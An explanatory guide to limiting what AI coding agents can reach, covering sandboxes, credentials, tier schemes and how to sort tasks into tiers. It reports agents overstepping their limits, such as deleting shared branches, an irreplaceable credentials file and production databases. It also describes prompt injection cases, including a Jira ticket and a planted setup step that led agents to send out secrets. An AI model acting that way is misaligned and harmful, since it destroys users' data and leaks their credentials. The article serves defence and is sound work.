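# Tiered permissions for AI coding tools: local assistance, cloud agents, secrets and tool allow-lists

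## What AI coding tools can reach and how that causes harm

AI coding tools are programs that use a large language model to write or change software. The simplest kind, the autocomplete assistant, suggests the next few lines of code in the programmer's editor. A coding agent takes a task in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests", and carries it out by reading files, editing them and running commands. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are coding agents. Some agents run on the developer's own computer while the developer watches, and others run unattended on a remote machine that exists only for the task. A team that uses several of these tools has to decide how much access each one gets to its computers, accounts and data. One way is to use tiered permissions, where the team sorts its work into a few classes, or tiers, and sets fixed limits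 on what the tools can access in each.

### From suggested text to executed commands

An autocomplete assistant sends the code around the cursor to a model, which returns a likely continuation. The editor shows this in grey and adds it to the file only if the developer presses a key to accept it. Developers do accept code with security holes, but a bad suggestion does damage only if the developer accepts it and the team's existing tests and review miss the problem. Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* contrasts the company's agent with inline assistants "that only see the current file". Many assistants now draw on more files than that, but they still only suggest changes.

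A coding agent runs in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex. The program around the model, often called the harness, combines the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which ends the turn. By then the agent may have made hundreds of tool calls.

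Asked to "fix the failing tests", an agent might call tools to run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant file, edit it and run the tests again. Each step depends on the output of the one before, so a developer cannot review the agent's actions beforehand the way they could review a script.

The model has no direct access to the computer. It produces text, and the harness treats some of that text as requests, which it can refuse. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel that arbitrates access, and the tools to system calls. The paper studies general-purpose assistants and sets coding agents aside as more tightly controlled, but the loop is the same. The loop also puts tool output in the same prompt as the developer's instructions. The model therefore receives text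 from a web page or a code comment alongside text from the developer, and nothing in the loop itself reliably keeps the two apart.

### What an agent inherits from the developer

When a developer starts an agent in a terminal, the operating system runs it under the developer's account, so the agent can do whatever the developer can do unless its access is restricted. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

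An AI coding tool that runs under a developer's account can read the whole home folder, including other projects and the files that hold keys for servers and cloud services. It can also start any installed program, and some of those programs are already logged in. For example, a developer who signed in to a cloud provider's command-line program last week probably left a token on the disk, and the program will use that token for any process that starts it under the same account. Passwords and keys are also often stored in environment variables, which are named values that every command in the session can read. The machine may also be able to reach internal services that are not accessible from the public internet.

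*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for access that a process has because of where it runs, rather than because someone granted it for the task. This access can extend beyond the machine. Many teams test and deploy code through an automated pipeline that has its own production credentials, and an agent that can start the pipeline gains indirect use of them.

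Asking the developer for approval limits what a coding tool can reach less than it seems to. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the developer started it. But Anthropic notes in its security documentation that an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user account can. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* gives staff a similar warning about authentication keys and protected university data.

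The harm from a wrong action depends largely on whether anyone can undo it, and developers use version control to undo changes to code. Most teams keep their code in a repository, a folder whose history is recorded by a program called git. A commit is one saved set of changes. A branch is a separate line of commits, where a developer can work without disturbing the main version. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review a branch and merge it into the main one. Developers usually push, or upload, their commits to a shared copy on a hosting service such as GitHub. Agents handle all of this themselves. Anthropic says that Claude Code, for example, writes commit messages, creates branches and opens pull requests.

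A bad edit to committed code is easy to undo because git still has the old version. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it. Neither helps with a deleted database or a deployment that has already gone out, and git has no copy of a file that nobody committed.

### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

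An overeager agent pursues the developer's goal but does more than the developer would approve. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often coding agents take unauthorized actions when nobody is attacking them. They wrote 500 harmless requests that an agent could complete without overstepping, and planted traps around them. In one, the agent has to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, which looks outdated but contains the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6, deleted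 everything. Across four agent products, the share of runs with at least one unauthorized action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, and the product mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code with its permission gate off. OpenHands completed about 75% of tasks and Claude Code about 70%, though the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out.

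These rates are probably too high. When a person rechecked 50 of the verdicts, about a quarter of the runs that the automatic judge had flagged were fine, all of them in one type of scenario. A second measurement, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but it generated its scenarios specifically to draw that behaviour out. The figures are therefore much more useful for comparing set-ups than for predicting how many of a team's own tasks will go wrong. Agents have also caused damage outside the laboratory. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that in 2026 erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backup stored beside it.

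In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it may treat a shared resource as a test copy, or somebody else's branch as its own. Another case from Anthropic's log is an example, although the article does not sort its cases by cause. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague.

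In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in a file, web page or tool output, and an agent that reads it follows the outsider's instructions instead of the developer's. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven demonstrated attacks on agents. In one, text in a ticket on Jira, a task tracker, led the agent in the code editor Cursor to leak secrets from the repository and cloud credentials from the developer's machine. The attack worked only where the developer had switched off approval prompts.

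Model makers may never fix prompt injection because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents are supposed to change course based on what they read. An agent would be of little use if it could not take direction from a tool's documentation, or from a bug report that mentions a second bug. Whether a change of course is wanted or an attack depends on who wrote the text and how far the change goes, and current agents have poor ways to check who wrote it.

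The fourth cause is a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it was describing its own models at that date. A team can set limits without deciding whether the statement still holds, because the same limits apply to all four causes.

### Why a limit on reach works whatever the cause

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. The principle of least privilege keeps the blast radius small by giving a program only the access its task requires. If an agent's token cannot delete branches on the shared server, a delete command will fail there whether the agent went beyond its task, misread a name or followed instructions a stranger wrote in a ticket.

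Training and instructions only make a bad action less likely. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the input; a check that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find. Written instructions are even weaker. Pirch and colleagues observe that security guidance in an agent's instruction files acts only through the model, so later text in the same prompt can override it. Detailed instructions from early in a session can also be lost when Claude Code replaces a long conversation with a summary.

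Telling an agent what it may touch still seems to help, though how much varies a great deal. Qu and colleagues ran 76 hand-picked scenarios twice, once with a paragraph that spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch and once without it. Removing the paragraph raised Claude Code's rate of overeager runs from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, a model from another maker. In the larger, randomized set, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the scope takes little effort, but a few Sonnet 4.6 runs overstepped even with the paragraph included.

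Goel compared the two approaches in a small test with OpenAI's model GPT-5.1, using ten runs per condition. The agent exposed secrets stored in environment variables in all ten runs, but in none after Goel removed them. Filtering planted instructions out of repository files reduced unsafe runs only from nine to five. Ten runs with one model cannot establish a rate, but the first result is expected because a command cannot read a variable that has been removed.

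Limiting what an agent can reach gets in the way of legitimate work and does not prevent damage inside the boundary. The `.env.old` file was in the folder the agent had to tidy, so a rule confining the agent to that folder would not have saved the file, though a backup would have.

Choosing the right limit is harder because it depends on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. Under least privilege, the tool could open that one page and write in its comment box, but could reach nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the tool needs different permissions. Nobody yet has a dependable way to derive such a policy from each request. Tiers are a coarse substitute because they set limits in advance for a class of work, so some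 tasks get more access than they need.

### Permission, sandbox and authorization

Three controls limit what an agent can do, and people often confuse them. Permission determines whether a tool call may run. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can access while it runs. Authorization determines what the agent's credentials let it do on other systems.

Suppose an agent needs a charting library and requests `npm install` with the library's name (npm is the standard package installer for JavaScript). The harness checks permission before running the command. In Claude Code's manual mode, it prompts the developer unless a rule already allows the command, and people who see many such prompts tend to stop reading them closely. In auto mode, the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions from version 2.1.283 on, a reviewing model evaluates the call. By default, that model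 allows packages already named in the project's dependency list, but a new library isn't on the list, so the model has to evaluate whether to allow it.

When a person or an automated system approves an `npm install` command, the permission check covers only the command as written. npm then downloads the library and its dependencies, any of which may include a script that runs during installation and that no permission check has examined.

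According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as of June 2026 Claude Code's sandbox used the operating system to restrict npm and every process npm started. They could write only inside the project folder and needed approval to contact a new internet domain. But by default, a sandboxed command could still read `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, where server and cloud keys are usually stored, unless someone added those paths to a deny list. An install script could therefore read a key, though it could send the key only to an approved address. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. In both Claude Code and Codex, tools from MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to outside services, run outside the sandbox.

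Permission rules and the sandbox apply only on the developer's machine. If a key leaks, or the agent pushes the updated project to GitHub, what the remote service accepts depends on the credential. For example, a token that can only download packages cannot be used to publish a tampered one under the developer's name. The package registry enforces that restriction, so it holds on any machine where the token is used.

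Anthropic's hosted cloud sessions are an example of authorization. The developer's GitHub credential never enters the virtual machine where the agent runs. A proxy on Anthropic's side attaches it to outgoing GitHub traffic and rejects any request to delete a branch. GitHub controls which branches the agent may update by applying the repository's protection rules to the access the developer connected. If that access can bypass a rule, as an administrator's often can, the agent can bypass it too.

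## Deciding which work goes to autocomplete, a local agent or a cloud agent

A team can sort most of its coding work by asking four questions about each task. Does it read text from outsiders? Does it need secrets or private data? Can it change or contact outside systems? Can a person watch it and undo the result? The first three identify the tasks where a prompt injection could do the most damage, and the fourth matters for harm from any cause.

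### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The first three questions draw on two rules from 2025. One is the "lethal trifecta", named by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it out. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks, and advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three.

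The trifecta covers only stolen data, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. Planted instructions could also lead an agent to delete files or publish a bad release. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases too. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
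- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start again with an empty context, Meta says the agent must not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the team must have "another reliable means of validation". An agent may also change configuration partway through a task. For example, it could research a problem on the open web without private access, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

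Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. In an addition to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison noted that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe, even though an agent with no access to private data can still do harm. It could, for example, close genuine bug reports or post spam under the company's name.

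Meta intended the rule to apply until agents could reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Anthropic now claims to be close. In August 2026 it published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's auto mode. In an entry under *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison says he wants more independent confirmation and still plans to keep harmful tools and data away from his agents. He has good reason for caution. In October 2025, researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their methods to each defence, the researchers got through most of them more than 90% of the time.

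### Answering the four questions

A coding agent almost always reads text from outsiders, because library code, error messages and documentation all count. Meta describes a hypothetical internal coding agent that avoids this by filtering everything it reads by author, with people correcting the filter's mistakes. A small team that depends on hundreds of open-source packages will struggle to do the same, so it should usually answer yes to the first question and limit the agent in another way.

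Private source code counts as private data even when it contains no passwords. The team should also count everything the session can reach, even if the task doesn't need it. For example, an agent with a connected email account has access to private messages while it fixes a test.

The third question is harder because nearly every useful task changes something. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a helpful measure, the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. In OpenAI's example, an agent fixing a parser bug in a private repository may run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but it may not merge the change. Text planted in the repository could lead the agent to propose switching off a security test, but the proposal would still have to get past the repository's rules and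 a reviewer. This protection fails if pushing a branch automatically starts a pipeline with production credentials, because the effect then comes before the review.

Supervising an agent is less reliable than it sounds. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Being able to undo an agent's work is therefore often more useful than a promise to supervise it.

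Some teams depend almost entirely on rollback. In an October 2026 entry collected in *268 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, Willison describes Spawn, a multiplayer game whose agents change the live code and release it every hour. The company says it can roll back a broken change in 30 seconds, but a rollback cannot retrieve data that has already leaked. Willison has trouble imagining the same approach for software with higher stakes.

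The answers lead to a tier as follows:

1. If the developer only needs a few lines of code at the cursor, use autocomplete.
2. If the task needs an agent and the first three answers are all yes, remove one. The team could withhold the private data, block outside addresses, or split the work between sessions. If it cannot remove any of them, a person has to supervise the agent and approve the risky step.
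3. If no more than two remain and a person can reject or reverse the result, the task can run unattended in the cloud.
4. Give other agent tasks to a supervised local agent. Where nobody could undo an action, the agent should only prepare it and a person should carry it out.

A task that qualifies for the cloud can still run on the developer's machine, for instance because it needs files that exist only there.

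Sorting tasks one at a time misses the ways agents affect one another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes counting the permissions of every agent that a given agent can influence. If one agent writes a file that another reads, the first may be able to steer the second. The paper is theoretical and treats such a link as potential exposure, without claiming that an attack would succeed. Teams still have reason to check what their agents pass to each other.

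### What autocomplete leaves open

Autocomplete cannot run a command, delete a file or push a branch, so it cannot cause most of the harm described in the previous section. It still sends code away from the machine and can suggest bad code.

Unless the model runs locally, the assistant has to send the surrounding code to a provider. Anthropic notes in its isolation guide, as of November 2026, that Claude Code sends prompts and the files it reads to the model provider with or without a sandbox. The same applies to autocomplete with a remote model. If a developer has a configuration file open, the text it sends may include a password. Before switching the assistant on, the team should find out what the provider keeps and which files the assistant can exclude.

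A team that cannot send its code to a provider can run a model itself. Raschka's *Using Local Coding Agents* explains how to combine an open-weight model, which anyone can download, with a coding agent on the same machine. The tutorial is about agents, but a team can also use a local model for autocomplete. The team then has to supply the hardware and maintain the model, and it may get weaker suggestions.

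Flawed suggestions cause harm later, when someone runs the code. For example, the assistant may suggest importing a package that does not exist. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, cites 2024 research showing that models frequently invent package names and that attackers exploit this. If an attacker has published malware under the invented name, the developer's next install command may download it. Developers may accept a suggestion without checking the package name, so someone should verify each new package before anyone installs it.

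### Published tier schemes

Few teams publish rules for what their agents may do. Madatha searched 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 agent configuration files. Fewer than 1% of these declared permission boundaries, compared with 33% of the files that define automated pipelines on GitHub. Madatha calls the comparison indicative only, because the search found just 31 genuine declarations and the tool that read the files was fragile. Some teams may also keep their permission settings outside the repository.

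Madatha's own scheme assigns each agent to one of five tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | File access | Can run shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploring and reviewing code | Read and search | No |
| Scribe | Scanning code and writing documentation | Read, and write in declared folders | No |
| Operations | Git, pipelines and deployment | Read and write | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
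| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

These tiers specify an agent's tools but not where it runs. Location matters most for the three tiers with a shell, because agents in those tiers inherit the developer's access when they run on an unprotected laptop. The readonly and scribe tiers are a useful addition to a three-tier policy. For example, a team might let an agent review pull requests without letting it edit files or run anything.

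Madatha's software checks each agent's definition when a developer installs it and rejects any that exceeds its tier. These checks worked as designed in tests with deliberate violations. After installation, enforcement depends on the product. Madatha found that, as of June 2026, Claude Code enforced an agent's list of tools while it ran, but Codex and several others did little or nothing to enforce limits written into an agent's definition. Madatha did not measure how the scheme affected developers' work.

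In *AI Agent Permissions*, Turk publishes a working team's policy for Claude Code and Codex. The policy sets permissions by command rather than by agent. The agent may edit files, commit changes locally and run tests without asking. It has to ask before it pushes a branch, opens a pull request or installs dependencies. The policy blocks deployments and pushes to the main branch, even if a developer would approve them. The reasoning is that most development work is local and reversible, so prompts should appear only when the agent is about to affect something shared.

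This is a sensible starting point for a supervised local agent, but the policy still needs a sandbox, because an agent that can edit files and run tests can effectively run any code it writes. The post reports that approval fatigue has gone but gives no figures. Claude wrote the post from a developer's prompt and the team's repository, so its claims about results deserve some caution.

### The dispute over local and cloud agents

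Some developers think coding agents should run only in the cloud. The essay *Agentics* compares giving an agent unlimited access to a laptop full of server keys, contracts and personal documents to giving a smart but untrained intern the same access. It argues that agents should ideally be autonomous, easy to set up and secure, but that in practice a team can have only two of the three.

In the author's setup, each session gets a fresh virtual machine, and a script copies in the repositories and installs the software they need. A proxy keeps the real keys off the machine, as Anthropic's does with GitHub credentials. If the agent wrecks the machine, the team discards it. An event such as a bug report can also start an agent when no developer is at a keyboard. The author's company sells a service of this kind, which is a reason to treat the security claims carefully. The author is frank about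 the work involved, though, and estimates that a team would need a month to build its own version.

The same essay harshly criticizes local agents that ask permission for each step, because the developer spends the day pressing Enter while the credentials are still on the laptop. On this view, the middle tier is slower than an unattended agent and more dangerous than autocomplete. Anthropic's 13.6% figure supports the criticism. If people approve most dangerous commands anyway, the prompts take up developers' time without providing the intended supervision.

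Supporters of local agents can answer that a policy like Turk's removes most of the prompts, and that moving to the cloud has its own drawbacks. A cloud machine starts with whatever is in the repository. It lacks the developer's test database and any services reachable only from the office network. It may also lack uncommitted edits, although Claude Code can upload a local repository when it starts a cloud session. Someone has to supply whatever is missing, and each addition gives the agent more to leak or damage. The developer also may not discover an early misunderstanding until the finished pull request arrives.

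Running an agent in the cloud does not guarantee isolation either. OpenAI notes that a remote agent may still use tools and connections inside the company's network. Anthropic warns that any set-up with outside network access can leak data the agent can read. A disposable machine protects the laptop, but it doesn't protect a customer database if the agent has the password.

The objection to the middle tier is strong when permission prompts are the only protection. It is much weaker when a local sandbox limits the damage and the developer is directing the work, for example by choosing between two fixes or explaining why a test exists. If the developer does little except approve commands, the task probably belongs with a cloud agent.

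In November 2026 Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released software for a compromise between local and cloud agents, which they call external sandboxes. The agent stays on the developer's machine, close to the developer's work, but sends its code to run in a separate sandbox with its own list of permitted addresses. The sandbox restricts only that code, and any other tools the agent has keep their usual access.

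### Sorting five tasks for a ten-person team

Suppose ten developers maintain a web product. Their code is in private repositories on GitHub, customers report bugs on a public page, and the production database holds customer records. The team might answer the four questions like this:

| Task | Text from outsiders | Secrets or private data | Outside changes or contact | Watch and undo | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
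| Completing a function | Little | Nearby code | Model provider only | Yes | Autocomplete |
| Fixing a failing test | Some, in libraries and errors | Private code | Model provider only | Yes | Supervised local agent |
| Upgrading a dependency in 40 repositories | Yes | Private code | Downloads and pull requests | Reviewers can reject each change | Cloud agent |
| Answering public bug reports | Yes | None, if the agent sees only public material | Public replies | A person can check each draft | Cloud agent that drafts replies |
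| Migrating a production database | Little | Customer records and credentials | Yes | Undo may be impossible | Supervised local agent writes the script, a person runs it |

Autocomplete is enough for completing a function, because the developer can read a short suggestion in full before accepting it. If the function depends on several other files, or the developer wants the tests run after each attempt, the task needs a supervised local agent. If a contract forbids sending the code to a provider, the model must run on the team's own hardware.

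Fixing a failing test usually suits a local agent, because the developer can supervise it and often knows something the code does not record, such as whether the test or the program is wrong. Git can undo the agent's edits if the developer commits any existing work first. The agent should run in a sandbox with test credentials only. A cloud agent that opens a draft pull request is a better choice if the test takes an hour to run or fails only on the team's build server. If the test needs a production password, the developer should replace the password with a substitute before any agent works on the test.

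**Upgrading a dependency in 40 repositories.** Few developers want to supervise the same change 40 times, and the new package may run its own code during installation. A disposable container keeps that code off their machines. However, the answers to the first three questions are all yes, so the team has to restrict one of the three. It can limit network access to the package registry and GitHub, and let the agent open draft pull requests but not merge them. Data can still leave through a permitted address, so each container should hold only one repository to limit what a malicious package could read.

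A developer should do the first upgrade with a local agent to find out what breaks. The remaining 39 pull requests come to about four per person, and releasing them in batches would give reviewers more time with each one. Repositories without good tests should stay with a local agent, because their reviewers would have little evidence that the upgrade works. If merging a change deploys it automatically, someone has to be ready to roll it back.

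**Answering public bug reports.** Anyone, including an attacker, can write a bug report. Willison's original article describes a GitHub MCP server that could read public reports, open private repositories and create pull requests, so one tool had all three parts of the trifecta. This team should give its agent the public documentation and the reports but no access to private code. The agent drafts a reply and a person posts it.

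Some reports will require investigating the private code. The team can give that work to a second agent, but Parisel's argument applies because the first agent's summary could contain an attacker's instructions. A developer should therefore read the report and write the second agent's task in their own words. The second agent may still encounter outsiders' text elsewhere, so it also needs limits on outside contact. If the product were open source and the agent had no secrets, the team might let it post replies itself and accept the occasional bad one. Spawn goes much further and sends bug reports from its in-game assistant straight to an agent, which often releases a fix within an hour, but this is a poor model for a team with customer records to protect.

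**Migrating a production database.** A mistake could destroy customer records, and restoring a backup may lose everything customers entered after it was made. An agent can still save time by writing the migration script and testing it on a database of invented records, since a copy of the real one would expose customer data to the agent. A person then reviews the script, confirms that a separate backup can be restored, and runs the migration.

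Madatha's operations tier would allow an agent to handle deployments, while Turk's policy blocks them completely. The stricter rule makes more sense for this team. A migration that only adds an empty column is easier to reverse, so the team could let its normal deployment pipeline run the script after a person approves it, still without giving the agent production credentials.

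## Confining an agent that runs on the developer's machine

Before using a local agent for supervised work, a team should remove any inherited access the work doesn't need. Most coding agents now include a sandbox for this, so the team doesn't need a separate machine. Teams that want a stronger boundary can put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine.

### How a local sandbox works

Programs cannot use the disk or the network directly. They have to ask the kernel, the central part of the operating system, and each request is a system call. A sandbox gives the kernel rules to apply to one program's system calls. Suppose an agent wants to run a project's tests:

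1. The harness starts the test command in a sandbox whose rules allow writing only in the project folder.
2. Each time the command tries to open or change a file, the kernel checks the path against the rules. A write inside the project folder succeeds, and a write elsewhere in the home folder fails with an error.
3. Any program that the tests start inherits the same rules, as do the programs that it starts in turn.
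4. The command has no direct route to the internet. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it can only reach a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic. The proxy checks the requested address against a list and asks the developer about new ones.

Child processes inherit a sandbox's restrictions, so the sandbox covers what a permission check misses, such as the scripts that npm runs during installation. For this reason, *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which NVIDIA's AI Red Team published in January 2026, describes checks in the harness as insufficient. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, already offered rules that block commands by name, but it added a sandbox because an agent can usually get the same result with a differently worded command.

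macOS includes Seatbelt, which enforces a written profile on a command and everything it starts. The profile can restrict system calls in general, or the reading and writing of individual files. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but the code editor Cursor uses it because Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and because Chrome still depends on Seatbelt (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*).

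Linux has several mechanisms that products combine in different ways:

- **bubblewrap** starts a command in a namespace, a private view of the system. The harness chooses which folders appear in that view and which of them the command can change.
- **Landlock** restricts which files a process can use.
- **seccomp** blocks chosen types of system call. It can't easily tell which file a call concerns, so Cursor pairs it with Landlock.

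Codex uses bubblewrap with seccomp. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, and a team can add a seccomp filter that stops commands from contacting other programs on the same machine through Unix sockets. The filter matters because some of those programs, such as Docker's background service, can control the whole computer.

Support varies more on Windows. Claude Code, Cursor and Zed all rely on WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows. Codex and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool have native Windows sandboxes, but Copilot's requires a recent version of Windows 11.

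### Why a sandbox needs both file and network limits

A command that can read the developer's server keys can also send them to a stranger unless the sandbox limits network access. The sandbox also needs to restrict which files a command can change. Otherwise, a command could add a line to `~/.zshrc`, a file of instructions that many Macs run whenever the developer opens a terminal. That line would run outside the sandbox, with the network access the sandbox was supposed to block.

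When an agent's file access and network access are both limited, each limit still depends on the other. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys", which are used to log in to servers. But the default settings let Claude Code read those keys, so the claim depends on the network limit. The keys can still be stolen if the developer approves the wrong address, or if an approved service accepts uploads from anyone.

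Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes what can happen without either limit. During an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude Code sent out the credentials 24 times.

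Most defences inside the model are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so there was no such departure to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only limiting what the agent could reach would have stopped the attack, either by keeping the credentials away from it or by blocking the outgoing request regardless of its purpose. Repeating one prompt 25 times doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that rate.

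Claude Code's default sandbox would have been a weak defence here, because its only safeguard would have been asking the employee to approve a new address. An employee who has just agreed to run a colleague's prompt may well approve that too. To stop the attack reliably, the team would have to block access to the file or refuse connections to unlisted addresses without asking.

### Defaults in five products

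The table compares the default limits in five products. A hook is a command that git or the agent's harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as before a commit. A language server is a background program that analyses code for the editor. The entries come from the makers' documentation and engineering posts, except the one on Copilot's built-in file tools, which comes from *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, an independent note from August 2026.

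| | Claude Code (June–July 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | Cursor (February 2026) | Copilot command-line tool (November 2026) | Zed (release 1.14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At first start** | Off | On | In use for a third of requests on supported systems | Off | On |
| **Readable files** | Whole disk, including stored keys | No read limit among the listed defaults | Blocks files listed in `.cursorignore` | Repository, some system folders and developer-tool files | No read limit among the default rules |
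| **Writable files** | Project folder | Project and temporary folders | Depends on workspace and administrator settings | Working folder, temporary folders, `.git` and some caches | Project folders, except `.git` |
| **Network** | Asks about each new domain | Off | Asks before internet access | Internet on, local network off | Off until the user grants access |
| **Protected configuration** | Claude Code's settings files | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Git hooks and settings, `.vscode`, parts of `.cursor` | Repository files cannot change sandbox settings | `.git` |
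| **Outside the sandbox** | Built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers, language servers | MCP servers | Sandbox described for terminal commands only | Built-in file tools, which follow the rules in software only | Editing tool, MCP and language servers, external agents |

A team should check these entries again before relying on them. Copilot's sandbox isolated only shell commands when GitHub (2026) released it as a preview in June. By November, it also covered MCP servers and language servers by default. The August note describes the developer's home folder as readable, but as of November the defaults no longer give access to the whole folder, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*.

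Read access is the biggest gap in most of these products. In Claude Code, a team can block reads of the whole home folder and then allow the project folder again. Version 2.1.187 added a credentials setting that blocks named credential files and removes sensitive environment variables before each sandboxed command. Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, recommends configuring this setting first.

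These settings restrict only shell commands. Anthropic warns that blocking a path in the sandbox does not stop Claude Code's built-in Read tool from opening it, and that the sandbox's domain list does not limit the built-in web tool. The team therefore needs a separate permission rule to block the Read tool from the same file. The University of Vermont tells its staff to use a managed deny rule for anything Claude should never access, because users cannot override the rule.

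Copilot's defaults restrict which files commands can read more than most tools' defaults do, but they allow open internet access. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* states that the default also lets commands read developer-tool configuration, including tokens for package registries, which a malicious install script could send out. A team can turn off access to those files or list the addresses that commands may contact. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox forces all traffic through a proxy that enforces the list, but on Windows some programs can bypass the proxy.

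The products also differ in how they protect `.git`, the folder where git keeps a repository's history, settings and hooks. If an agent can change a hook, code it wrote may run outside the sandbox the next time the developer commits. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, and Zed does not even let its agent ask for write access. Committing requires writing to `.git`, so Zed's agent cannot commit from inside the sandbox, which conflicts with policies like Turk's that allow local commits without approval. Cursor protects only the hooks and settings, which seems a better compromise for a team that wants its agent to commit. Copilot leaves the whole folder writable by default.

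Some ordinary tools don't work in a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker among them and suggests running it outside, which restores the access that the sandbox had removed from Docker commands. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without a sandbox. The `failIfUnavailable` setting instead prevents Claude Code from starting.

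It's worth testing the sandbox before giving an agent real work. Codex has a command that runs any other command in its sandbox, and Copilot can show which files a command such as `npm install` could reach, without running the command. A developer can also put a fake key in the home folder and check that a sandboxed command can't read it.

Even a well-configured sandbox doesn't protect the developer from code run outside it. An agent can write a build script inside the project, and the developer may later run it in an ordinary terminal with full access. Zed acknowledges that sandboxing alone cannot prevent all such cases. Developers should therefore read the agent's changes before running them, or run them in the same sandbox.

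### Codex's sandbox mode and approval policy

Codex has separate settings for what the agent can reach and when it has to ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three common sandbox modes:

- **`read-only`** lets the agent inspect files but not edit them or run commands without approval.
- **`workspace-write`** lets it edit files in the project and run routine commands there. This is the default for local work.
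- **`danger-full-access`** removes the file and network limits.

The approval policy also has three common values. With `untrusted`, Codex asks for approval before running any command outside a small set treated as safe. With `on-request`, it works freely in the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside it. With `never`, it doesn't ask.

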